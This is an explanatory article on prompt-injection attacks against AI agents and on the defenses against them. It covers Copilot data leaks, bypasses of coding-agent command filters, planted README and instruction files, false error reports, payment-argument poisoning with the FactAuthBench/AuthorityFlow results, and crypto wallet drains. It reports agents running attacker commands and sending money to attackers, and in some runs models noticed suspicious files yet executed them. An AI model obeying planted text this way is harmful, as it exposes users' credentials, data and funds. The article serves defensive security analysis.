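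Aim Labs, which found the flaw, says on its *EchoLeak* page that it could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, retrieved files, and the names of the user and the organisation. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, but Aim Labs thinks it very likely that organisations using the default settings had been at risk. Microsoft rated the flaw "critical", with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

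Aim Labs found the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed the full fix in May, before the public announcement on June 11. This timeline comes from Reddy and Gujral's case study *EchoLeak* (2025), which has the same title as Aim Labs' page. The attack got past three defenses that Copilot had at the time: a classifier meant to catch planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of approved servers for images.

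Aim Labs calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on an AI agent that needs no action from the victim. That claim is open to dispute, because the researcher who wrote Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* had reported a ChatGPT leak that also required no click in early 2023. Aim Labs distinguishes its discovery from earlier attacks that worked only if the user pointed the chatbot to malicious material, or that could steal only limited data. The demonstration proved that the flaw was real, but it gives no success rate to compare with Imprompter's.

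### Blocking images, removing links and checking addresses

Fu and colleagues reported the LeChat flaw to Mistral on September 9, 2024. Four days later, the company stopped LeChat from displaying images from outside servers, and the researchers confirmed that this fixed the leak. The fix works without detecting the attack, because the browser doesn't request outside images whatever the model writes. It also blocks harmless images, such as a photo of a hotel or a chart from a news site. Microsoft had already restricted images in Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red.

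Blocking images still leaves clickable links, so Microsoft also prevents its products from generating some untrusted links. A user may then have to search for a source that the answer could have linked to. Where Microsoft cannot block a leak, it relies on the user's consent. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. The company acknowledges that this makes its products less convenient.

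After EchoLeak, organisations could also keep outside emails away from Copilot. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot may then miss relevant information. It would miss a lot for someone whose work comes mostly from customers.

None of these bans would suit a browser agent, which has to open outside addresses to be useful. OpenAI has instead tried to distinguish safe addresses from unsafe ones. It started with images in December 2023, when ChatGPT began checking whether an outside image was safe before displaying it, as Willison reported in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (2023). OpenAI's iPhone and Mac apps lacked this check at first.

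OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that checking the server against a list of trusted sites is inadequate. Many trusted sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so the request may end up on an attacker's server. A short list also triggers frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people learn to click through the warnings.

OpenAI therefore checks the whole address, including the part that carries the data, which a list of trusted servers doesn't restrict. A separate program with no access to anyone's conversations explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The agent can automatically open any address on record. For any other address, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning. An address that the model has just built from a user's phone number is very unlikely to be on record.

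OpenAI applies the same mechanism to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches by its Deep Research agent. In some cases, the user sees the information the agent is about to send and decides whether to allow it. People can recognise their own phone number, so this decision is easier than approving an unfamiliar bank account.

The check can cause interruptions and detours for users, because the record may not include harmless addresses such as a page that went online this morning or a private link to a shared document. Embrace The Red calls the check a significant improvement but says that it can still leak small amounts of information and protects only those OpenAI products whose developers remember to use it. OpenAI notes that the check also doesn't cover the page's content, which may still contain harmful instructions.

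## Shell commands in coding agents

A browser agent can leak data by opening the wrong address, but a coding agent can do much more damage because developers give it a shell. It needs one for ordinary programming work, such as running tests, saving changes to the project's history and installing packages (ready-made code from other people). Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains that companies building agents often use existing command-line programs instead of writing a separate tool for each job, because those programs are fast and well tested, and using them saves development time. "RCE" stands for remote code execution, which means that an outsider runs code on someone else's machine.

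A command has the permissions of the account that runs it. On a laptop, this is usually the developer's own account, so the agent's commands can reach login keys, cloud credentials and every other project on the disk, as Adversa AI's *GuardFall* (2026) points out. Companies also run agents on build servers, which automatically test each proposed change to a program. A command there may reach the credentials the company uses to release its software.

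### Which commands run without asking

Many agents run some commands without asking the user for approval, because people who have to approve every command stop reading the requests.

One way to choose these commands is with a list of approved programs. The runtime immediately runs any program on the list and waits for the user before running others. Another way is with a list of forbidden text patterns, where the runtime runs any command that doesn't match. Some newer products use a second model to judge commands, including Anthropic's Claude Code in "auto mode" and OpenAI's Codex with "auto-review".

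Most agents also have a setting that turns the questions off. Teams often use it on build servers, where nobody is present to answer.

### Approved programs with unsafe arguments

Trail of Bits, a security firm, attacked three popular agents, which it did not name because the vendors were still dealing with the flaws. Each agent ran certain familiar programs, such as those for searching files, without approval. A single prompt was enough to make each agent run code of the testers' choosing without asking the user.

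The allowlists identified approved programs by name, but what a program does also depends on its arguments. Some ordinary programs have options that write files or start other programs, so an approved program can launch one that isn't on the list.

The first agent didn't restrict the options of an approved test-running program. The second agent's developers blocked the best-known dangerous options but missed others, and the testers combined two approved programs to get around the rest of the checks. In the third agent, the model could only fill in a search term, and the developer's code built the command around it. The testers got the model to supply a term that the search program treated as an option.

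Blocking dangerous options one by one is hard because a program with 30 on/off options has more than a billion combinations, and some options also accept free text. Trail of Bits considers lists of safe commands "fundamentally flawed" unless the agent also runs in an isolated environment. For agents like the third one, it recommends putting a standard marker before whatever the model supplies, so that the program treats it as data rather than as options.

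The testers typed their prompts directly, as a user would. Trail of Bits reports that the same prompts also work when an attacker plants them in code comments, public projects or log files.

### When the filter and the shell read different commands

Trail of Bits notes that most of the agents it sees pass commands directly to the program, without a shell. When there is a shell, the filter checks the text that the model wrote, but the shell rewrites that text under its own rules before running it. A command can therefore pass the filter and still do something forbidden.

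In May 2026, Adversa AI, another security firm, looked for this weakness in 11 of the most popular open-source agents. Its researchers found the code that checked commands in each agent and ran a set of test commands through it. In ten of the 11 agents, a harmful command could reach the user's machine. Five of those ten had a filter that could be bypassed, and the other five had no filter.

| Protection | Agents | Result |
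|---|---|---|
| Filter that checks the command's raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly every test command got through (16 of 16 on opencode, 22 of 23 on Goose) |
| Filter that first splits the command into parts | Cline (optional setting), Roo-Code | Some got through (2 of 13 on Cline, 4 of 18 on Roo-Code) |
| No filter, only the user's approval | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once approval is automatic |
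| Container, a separate environment that the user can throw away | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected the machine until the testers switched the container off |
| Filter that interprets the command much as the shell does | Continue | None of 21 ran without permission |

These fractions are not attack success rates, because an attacker who knows which two of the 13 commands get past Cline's filter will use one of them.

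Adversa AI then tested whole agents in a laboratory, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model. It planted commands in project files and in the responses of outside tools, then checked whether a marker file on the test machine had changed. The model reliably refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but wrote the same command when it appeared to be a routine step in building the project. The attacks also worked only if nobody was approving commands. Adversa AI argues that this is common on build servers, and that in some agents a file in the project can turn on automatic execution.

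Continue's filter splits the command as the shell would and asks the user whenever it can't determine in advance what the command will do, so it often asks about harmless commands. It also refuses a fixed set of destructive commands, whatever the settings. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the questions. In that mode, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, and the fixed list blocked the other six.

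### A planted README

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack on agents that check other people's code for security flaws. They took a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up places on a map, and added a harmful program disguised as part of a security check. They also edited the README, the file that introduces a project, to recommend running the check. Then they asked an agent to test the library's security.

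The AI Now Institute tested Claude Code in auto mode with three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8), and Codex in auto-review with GPT-5.5. All four models ran the harmful program. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran it anyway. The institute says it repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate.

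The wording seems to matter a lot. Earlier in the year, the maintainer of a testing library had planted a blunt instruction to delete code, and Claude Code detected it and stopped. The text in the README contained no such instruction. The Hacker News (2026) notes that it also triggered no warning, since a README is an ordinary text file found in nearly every project. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a similar demonstration that Mozilla's 0DIN team had published in June, in which routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch and run a harmful program.

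Nobody outside the experiment was harmed, and the version of the program that Milanov and Khlaaf published is harmless. They informed Anthropic and OpenAI of the attack, although it fell outside both companies' disclosure policies, which define the flaws each company accepts reports about.

### A false error report

The planted text can also come from outside the project. Many companies use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from their software. Websites send these reports with a key that is public by design, so a stranger can send one too. Tenet Security, a firm that specialises in AI agents, wrote false reports containing a command that looked like Sentry's own advice for fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent read the report and ran the command with the developer's full privileges.

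*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agentjacking worked 85 percent of the time across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It worked even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use this way.

Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test code, including one at a company worth about $250 billion. The code was meant to confirm that the attack worked, and the reports describe no theft. According to CPO Magazine, it was unclear at the time whether criminals had used the method.

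Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3, 2026. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", as The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports. Sentry added a filter, but it blocks only one specific string, so an attacker can get past it by writing a different command. Sentry does have a point, because a service that collects error reports has to accept text it did not write.

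### Attacks on real users

On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack on one of the firm's customers. Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they start, and someone had planted one in the customer's Downloads folder that told the agent to install a known malicious package. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security's software stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, and that the firm could not determine how the file got there.

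Forever Security then tested similar files. *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts, and that about half of the firm's customers start coding agents in the Downloads folder. The firm sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if these numbers look alarming, but the planted file is evidence that someone was trying this outside a laboratory. Google Cloud describes another real case, in which a fake coding challenge contained a malicious settings file. Google's analysts linked it to an attacker they were already tracking.

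Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to plant any text. Many software companies publish guidance files that tell agents how to install their products. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* reports that researchers scanned 6,214 web domains of large technology companies, defense contractors and other big firms. They found 120 sites whose guidance files mentioned packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them.

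According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, the first report arrived after four minutes, and others came from agents at Fortune 500 companies. The researchers also found one case where someone had already done this with real malware. The agents were following a company's own instructions, and their commands became dangerous only when an outsider registered the missing name.

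### How exact did the output have to be?

The attackers and testers in these reports used readable text, which they left unchanged in the guidance-file study. None of the reports describes an automated search for an optimised input.

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote their readable text for Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on two other Anthropic models and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By contrast, the inputs Hayase and colleagues optimised for one chat model never produced an exact match on another.

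Most of the attacks did not need one exact command either. In the README case, the agent sometimes ran the recommended script and sometimes started the harmful program directly. Both commands had the same effect, but an exact-match test would have counted only one as a success.

Some parts of a command may still need to be exact. A package name with one wrong letter refers to a different package or to none, and the search term in Trail of Bits' third attack had to reach the program unchanged. In both cases, the model could copy the text from its input.

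### Forbidden strings, permitted operations and isolation

Lists of forbidden strings do so badly because many different commands can have the effect an attacker wants. Suppose there are 1,000 such commands and a filter blocks 990 of them. The attacker writes the planted text and can name one of the ten that remain, so the filter is much weaker than it would be if the model picked among the 1,000 at random, when it would stop 99 percent of attacks. Adding patterns reduces the number of working commands left unblocked but doesn't eliminate them, and Adversa AI found that a filter with thirty patterns failed as often as one with three.

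With a list of permitted operations, the defender only has to check that each one is safe, rather than imagine every harmful command. Adversa AI's results for Cline give a rough idea of the difference. Of 13 test commands, 8 got through a filter that used only forbidden patterns, and 2 got through when the filter also used a list of permitted commands.

The list of approved commands has to be short, and it has to limit arguments as well as program names, because approving a whole search program also approves all of its options. An attacker can do little with a tool that only searches for text inside the project folder and always treats the search term as data.

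Even a fixed operation can be unsafe if it runs code from the project. In one of Adversa AI's experiments, the researchers hid a destructive step in the file that defines how a project runs its tests. The agent then wrote the ordinary command for running the tests, as it would have for a harmless project. A filter that checks only the model's output could not detect the attack, and banning the command would prevent the agent from testing its work.

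Isolation limits what a command can do, whichever command the model writes. Trail of Bits considers it the most effective defense. An agent can run in a container, or the operating system can restrict which files and network connections its commands may use. When Adversa AI had SWE-agent run a destructive command in its default container, the command destroyed files inside the container but left a marker file on the host machine untouched.

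The protection a container gives depends on what the developer puts inside it. If it holds the company's cloud credentials and has an open network connection, a harmful command can still send those credentials out. Both surveyed agents that use containers let users switch them off. Adversa AI found that people often do so on laptops and build servers, where containers can be inconvenient, and neither agent had another filter as a backup.

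The AI Now Institute is more sceptical of isolation, arguing that an attacker who can run code inside an isolated environment may find a way out. It points to two flaws that researchers found in Claude Code's isolation in 2026. Milanov and Khlaaf did not attempt an escape. They recommend that agents able to run arbitrary code never read untrusted material. This would prevent their attack, but also rule out much of what people use coding agents for, including reviewing open-source libraries. For most developers, an isolated environment without valuable credentials is a more practical precaution.

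### "Yes, I trust this folder"

Vendors also respond to some of these attacks by saying that the user accepted the risk. When a developer first opens a project in Claude Code, the agent asks whether they trust the folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) describes how a project's settings can name helper programs that give the agent extra tools, and can approve those programs in advance. The programs start as soon as the developer agrees to trust the folder, with the developer's full privileges and before the model has written anything.

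Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability. In its view, someone who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to everything in the project's configuration. The company had fixed an earlier flaw that let helper programs start before the developer answered, because that bypassed the question, but it considers running them afterwards intended behavior. This position has a sensible precedent, since developers have always run the build files of projects they downloaded, and those files can contain any command. Waizman (2026) makes the same comparison in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* when describing how Codex trusts a project's instruction file.

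Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic can set this boundary, but argues that users don't know what they are agreeing to. Older versions of Claude Code warned that the project's settings could run code, and let the developer trust the folder while keeping the helper programs off. Since version 2.1, the question has been more general, and "Yes" is the default answer. It says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but a helper program can read files anywhere on the machine.

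Adversa AI found the same basic behaviour in Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Gemini's prompt lists each helper program by name, Cursor's has a warning about them but no list, and Copilot's has neither. An Adversa AI spokesman told SecurityWeek that the problem was a convention shared across these tools. The firm wants a separate question about helper programs, with "No" as the default answer.

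When Claude Code runs unattended on a build server, it skips the consent question, so wording the question better would not help there. A stranger who proposes a change to a public project can include a settings file, and the agent may start the program named in that file. Adversa AI advises companies to run agents unattended only on code that someone has already reviewed, and to keep valuable credentials off those machines.

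The consent argument is also hard to apply to false error reports. A developer may have good reason to trust a project they wrote themselves, but Sentry can deliver a stranger's text to their agent months after they approved the folder.

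## Payment details and other altered arguments

The coding agents ran commands that their users had never wanted. In parameter poisoning, the agent performs the action its user asked for, but with an argument the attacker has changed. Suppose a small business tells its agent to pay a plumber's latest invoice, for $640. The plumber's account number is already among the business's saved payees, but someone has altered the invoice email to mention a new account. The agent calls the transfer tool with the right amount and reference, but with the new account number.

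Without the attack, the agent would have read the same email and called the same tool, so a monitor for unexpected actions has nothing to flag. Scanning the email for commands may not help either, since the email contains only a claim that the plumber has changed banks. Plumbers sometimes change banks, so the runtime can't reject every new account number. To catch the attack, a defense has to establish which source the number came from and whether that source was authorized to set it.

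Sometimes the harmful value doesn't appear in the planted text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. The planted text is a false correction to the total, so the agent halves the wrong number. If the dinner cost $120 and the false total is $1,200, the colleague receives $600 instead of $60. The agent calculates the $600 itself, so a search of the planted text for that number would find nothing. The money goes to the colleague, so an outsider would gain nothing from this version.

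### The FactAuthBench experiments

Wang, Ma and colleagues studied such attacks in detail in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (November 2026). They write a tool call as a pair (g, θ), where g is the tool and θ is its arguments. The attacker leaves g as the user intended and changes one or more values in θ, such as a recipient, an amount or a location. The change counts as an attack because the attacker's text had no authority to decide that value for the task.

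The attacker in their study can write or edit outside material such as email bodies, reviews and transaction notes, and may know the user's request and the agent's tools. The attacker can't alter the request, the developer's instructions, the tools or protected records such as the list of saved payees.

Transaction notes are a realistic route for an attack because the sender writes them. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, demonstrated this at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a target €0.02 with planted text in the description field. When the target asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the note and could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the banking app. The test didn't redirect a payment, but customers have good reason to trust messages from the bank's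 own assistant.

To measure parameter poisoning, Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench, 144 paired cases based on AgentDojo, a widely used simulated environment for testing attacks on agents. The cases cover banking, workplace chat in Slack, travel and office work. Each pair uses the same user request, once with clean data and once with the attacker's text added.

An attack succeeds if the attacker's text puts the attacker's intended value into a tool call that the runtime executes. Calls that a defense blocks don't count, nor do mistakes that produce a value that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's. For an account number, this means one argument must match exactly, while the rest of the output can vary. *CounterSteer* (2026), which tests a different defense, uses a similar criterion. It counts a changed argument as a compromise if the attacker was targeting that argument, but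 not if planted text only leaks into another part of a legitimate call.

With no defense, the attack succeeded in 93.06 percent of cases (134 of 144) on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it succeeded in 57.64 percent. The newer model may have been easier to poison because it reads its sources more thoroughly, making it more likely to find and use a planted value, but the experiments didn't test that explanation.

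### How AuthorityFlow checks an argument

Wang and colleagues also designed AuthorityFlow, a three-stage defense in which a second language model judges each tool call before the runtime executes it.

AuthorityFlow first determines which sources may be used to establish which facts. It divides each tool's output into regions that each have a single origin. In the plumber's case, the saved account number is one region and the body of the email is another. Each region gets a basic trust rating of high, low or unknown, based on its origin and who can edit it. A claim within the text that it is official can't raise that rating.

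AuthorityFlow then reads the user's request and the tool descriptions to work out what each region may determine in this task. For example, the email might be allowed to determine which job the invoice is for, but only the saved record may determine the account number. If the user had written "use the new account in today's email", the email would be allowed to determine the account number too. AuthorityFlow freezes these decisions before it looks at any proposed argument, so that a plausible-looking value can't influence them.

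In the next stage, AuthorityFlow traces where each value came from by listing the facts an argument depends on and finding the text that supports each one. In the dinner example, the amount depends on the total and the colleague's share, and the evidence for the total leads back to the false correction.

Finally, AuthorityFlow checks each fact f in two ways. S(E, f) is 1 if the evidence E really supports the fact, and A(r, f) is 1 if the source r may settle that fact in this task. An argument passes only under this condition:

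S(E, f) = 1 and A(r, f) = 1, for every fact f behind the argument and every source r in its evidence E

The email supports the plumber's new account number, so S is 1, but the email isn't allowed to decide account numbers, so A is 0. If the agent had instead misread a digit in the saved record, the record would have had authority but wouldn't have supported the number. AuthorityFlow stops the call in either case.

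With AuthorityFlow, the attack success rate fell to 9.03 percent on Qwen and 5.56 percent on GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues then removed parts of AuthorityFlow one at a time, using Qwen as the agent. The rate rose to 62.50 percent without the authority check and to 28.47 percent without the support check. Replacing the task-specific decisions with a fixed level of trust for each source hardly affected security, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 82.64 percent to 59.72 percent. For example, a rule that emails may never supply a value would stop the plumber attack, but it would also stop an agent from booking a restaurant that a friend had suggested by email.

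Without the tracing stage, the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell to 56.94 percent. Many legitimate values, such as the dinner share, depend on intermediate facts, so direct evidence alone can't justify them.

### Comparison with seven other defenses

Wang and colleagues ran the same cases against seven existing defenses. Two change what the model reads. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and Spotlighting marks that text so the model can recognize it. MELON reruns the task with the request hidden and treats a tool call as suspicious if it still appears. AttriGuard replays the run to see whether outside text caused a tool call. IPIGuard and DRIFT plan the tool calls in advance, and DRIFT also limits their arguments. CaMeL derives its plan from the user's request and uses fixed policies to restrict where data may go.

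In the table, "ordinary" is benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack. "Attacked" is the share of user tasks it completed despite an attack, and "success" is the attack success rate. All figures are given to one decimal place.

| Defense | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, attacked | Qwen, success | GPT-4o, ordinary | GPT-4o, attacked | GPT-4o, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
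| None | 90.3% | 3.5% | 93.1% | 81.9% | 27.8% | 57.6% |
| Sandwiching | 91.7% | 20.8% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 34.7% | 52.1% |
| Spotlighting | 92.4% | 25.7% | 69.4% | 84.7% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| IPIGuard | 70.8% | 16.7% | 47.9% | 81.9% | 20.1% | 67.4% |
| AttriGuard | 86.1% | 14.6% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 34.0% | 46.5% |
| MELON | 86.8% | 2.8% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 25.0% | 43.1% |
| DRIFT | 86.1% | 44.4% | 39.6% | 79.9% | 36.8% | 37.5% |
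| CaMeL | 43.8% | 29.2% | 0.7% | 39.6% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6% | 27.1% | 9.0% | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 84.7% | 58.3% | 9.0% | 75.0% | 60.4% | 5.6% |

The weak results for MELON and AttriGuard make sense given how they work. MELON hides the user's request, and without a request for a payment, a planted account number gives the agent no reason to pay anyone, so no payment appears. AttriGuard examines a tool call that the user's request would have caused even without the planted text. IPIGuard plans the sequence of calls, which helps little when the attack needs only the planned calls. GPT-4o was poisoned more often with IPIGuard than with no defense.

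CaMeL was by far the most secure defense. Only one of 144 attacks succeeded on Qwen, but the agent completed 43.75 percent of ordinary tasks, less than half as many as it did with no defense.

Whether CaMeL's added security justifies its lower task completion depends on how common attacks are and how much each one costs. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, of which 10 contain an attack. On the Qwen figures, it would complete about 821 of them with AuthorityFlow and about 436 with CaMeL. On average, 0.9 attacks would succeed with AuthorityFlow and 0.07 with CaMeL. The user of CaMeL would therefore have to do some 460 extra tasks by hand for each additional attack prevented. That is too much extra work for a firm that makes small payments, such as plumbers' bills, but it may be justified for one that makes million-dollar transfers.

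AuthorityFlow's advantage also disappears under attack, where its basic form completed slightly fewer tasks than CaMeL on both models. In roughly 64 percent of the attacked cases on Qwen, both the attack and the user's task failed, so anyone who could plant text could still stop a payment. The version with repair, which Wang and colleagues call purification, uses the results of the check to propose a corrected value, which must pass the same check before the call can run. This version raised completion of attacked tasks to 58.33 percent on Qwen without letting more attacks through.

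### A test written by the defense's own developers

AuthorityFlow's designers built the benchmark that produced these figures, so the figures may overstate its performance even if everyone involved was careful. The defense and the benchmark share the same idea of a correct answer, since both assume that some sources have the authority to settle a value and that the attacker can't alter those sources. That assumption holds for a plumber whose account is already saved, but a new plumber's account number may appear only on the invoice. AuthorityFlow then has to either trust the invoice or refuse to pay it.

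The rival defenses were also at a disadvantage because most of them target planted instructions, and Wang and colleagues ran them with their official code or default settings. The results are good evidence that those defenses leave a gap, but weaker evidence about how well their developers could close it.

A more serious omission is that the study reports no adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of AuthorityFlow. The model that judges each argument has to read the attacker's text, so planted text might mislead it as well as the agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this model needs to be more robust to adversarial reasoning and that it adds to the cost of running an agent.

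The choice of judge strongly affects the results even without such an attack. With Qwen as the agent, replacing the Qwen judge with GPT-4o raised the attack success rate from 9.03 to 15.28 percent. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, the rate was 24.31 percent, and completion of ordinary tasks fell to 62.50 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between agent and judge may be partly responsible. Their main results cast doubt on this, because the GPT-4o agent also had a Qwen judge by default, yet AuthorityFlow cut the attack success rate about tenfold for both agents. It seems more likely that the other two models are worse judges.

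The sample is also small. Thirteen successes in 144 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 15 percent, even if the cases are independent and typical of real use. The main finding still stands, because an attack that succeeds in 134 of 144 cases is a real problem for an undefended agent, whoever wrote the test. But 9 percent is not a reliable estimate of the rate to expect from AuthorityFlow in a real accounts department.

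### Agents that sent real money

Cryptocurrency agents provide some of the clearest demonstrations, because they can hold funds directly and nobody can reverse a completed transfer. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building such agents. Agents built with it collectively managed more than $25 million at the time.

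They first connected an agent to an account on X and gave it a wallet. A stranger's reply on X made the agent send the attacker 0.001 ether, a few dollars' worth, first on a test network and then with real funds. The agent's owner hadn't asked for any transfer, so this was not parameter poisoning. Marking outside text as untrusted data and instructing the model not to obey it stopped this attack.

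The same precaution failed against an attack on the agent's memory. The attacker wrote to the agent on Discord, a chat service, and the agent stored the message in a memory that it also used on X. Later another user, called Bob in the paper's example, asked the agent on X to send some ether. The agent sent it, but to the address in the attacker's stored message. Because the planted text came from another platform and an earlier conversation, checking Bob's request or the latest replies on X would not have revealed it.

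Patlan and colleagues also built a benchmark with more than 150 blockchain tasks and more than 500 attack cases. They found that warnings in the prompt did not protect the agent enough once an attacker had corrupted its memory. Training the model further worked considerably better and preserved its performance on single-step tasks.

A much larger loss followed on May 4, 2026. Bankr, whose bot carries out cryptocurrency transfers that people request in posts on X, had automatically created a wallet for Grok, xAI's chatbot. An attacker sent Grok an encoded message, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was a transfer request addressed to Bankr's bot, which carried it out. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the 3 billion stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

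According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Grok's X account controlled it completely. Grok only wrote a reply, which became a payment because Bankr's software treated public posts as instructions, much as a runtime treats a tool call.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but Bankr's developers left the block out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger one. About 80 percent of the money was returned, and what would happen to the rest was unsettled at the time. CryptoSlate argues that a list of approved recipients, a spending limit or a human confirmation would have changed the outcome. All three work outside the model, and the list of approved recipients would also have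 protected Bob.

Other attackers are trying similar things. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, the email security company Sublime Security described an invoice-fraud campaign that had added planted text aimed at email agents. The plumber's invoice example is therefore fairly realistic, though neither report establishes that an agent paid.

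### Signing the payee and the amount

Some payment schemes require the user to sign the details of a payment. Google announced one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes authentication standards. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

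AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out four steps for a purchase made while the user is present. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs it. The agent then drafts a "payment mandate", a record that authorizes the payment. The trusted surface, a separate program with no language model, shows the order and the payment to the user, who approves and signs them. Finally, the company that holds the user's payment credentials checks the mandate before releasing them.

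AP2's *Payment Mandate* has required fields for the payee and the amount. It also contains a hash of the merchant's order, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the order.

A digital signature gives the defender an exact-match test. If the user has signed a payment of $199.00 to one shop, and planted text later makes the agent change the amount to $199.01 or replace the shop, the signature no longer matches and the payment fails. The fingerprint also prevents an attacker from attaching a stolen mandate to another order. These checks run in ordinary code, so persuasive text has no effect on them.

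The signature does not correct errors that were already in the mandate when the user signed it. The agent drafts the mandate, and if planted text has already changed the payee, the trusted surface will display the wrong one. The user then has to notice the error, which is easier with a shop's name than with a plumber's account number, but not always easy. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, describes what happened after the shoe brand Russell & Bromley closed its website. Fraudsters set up copies of the site, and a scam-checking service found that ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shoppers. A customer who trusted such an answer would willingly sign a payment to the fraudster.

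AP2 also has a mode for users who are away. The user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the payment with its own key. The limits can include a list of allowed payees, a range for the amount and a total budget. In one documentation example, the user allows up to $200 for one named merchant, and the agent spends $199. An attacker could still use planted text to get the agent to choose a worse product from that merchant, but the loss couldn't exceed $200. If the user sets a maximum amount but no list of payees, the limits cap the loss but don't control who receives the money.

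Debi and Zhu (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, attacked the parts of a purchase that signatures don't cover. They built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 and AP2, then used planted text and text typed directly to the agent to change how it ranked products and to extract sensitive user data. Neither attack requires forging a signature, because the agent chooses a product before anyone signs and can leak data without making a payment.

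AP2 wouldn't yet help much with the plumber either. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the initial version supports "pull" payments such as cards, in which the merchant collects the money. Bank transfers, the usual way to pay an invoice in many countries, are planned for later.

### Who bears the loss

RUSI describes a hypothetical case similar to the plumber's. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000, and hidden text in one invoice gets the agent to use a fraudster's bank details. British rules offer two ways to recover the money, but neither clearly applies. The first covers payments the customer didn't authorize, but the bank can argue that the business authorized this one when it set up the agent. The second covers customers tricked into making a transfer. Its rules describe a fraudster who manipulates, deceives or persuades "a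 consumer", and don't specify what happens when the fraudster deceives software.

A signed mandate would settle part of this dispute because it records the payee and amount the customer approved. It would settle less if the customer had signed only a spending limit. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients, and notes that the rules don't make clear which of these a customer grants when setting up an agent. A business can make this distinction itself by letting its agent pay saved accounts and having a person confirm any new account number with the supplier, preferably by calling a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

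## One benchmark scored two ways: by tool name and by argument

Some tests record only which tools an agent used, so they can't distinguish a payment to a plumber from a payment to a thief made with the same tool. FactAuthBench could, because it checked which value ended up in the executed call. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) measured how much recording only the tools can distort a result.

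Shaw scored recordings of 258 attack runs in two ways. The first rule counted an attack as successful if the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, and 56 attacks (21.7 percent) met it. The second rule also required the arguments to match the attacker's goal. Only 3 attacks (1.2 percent) met that rule, so the first rule had misclassified the other 53.

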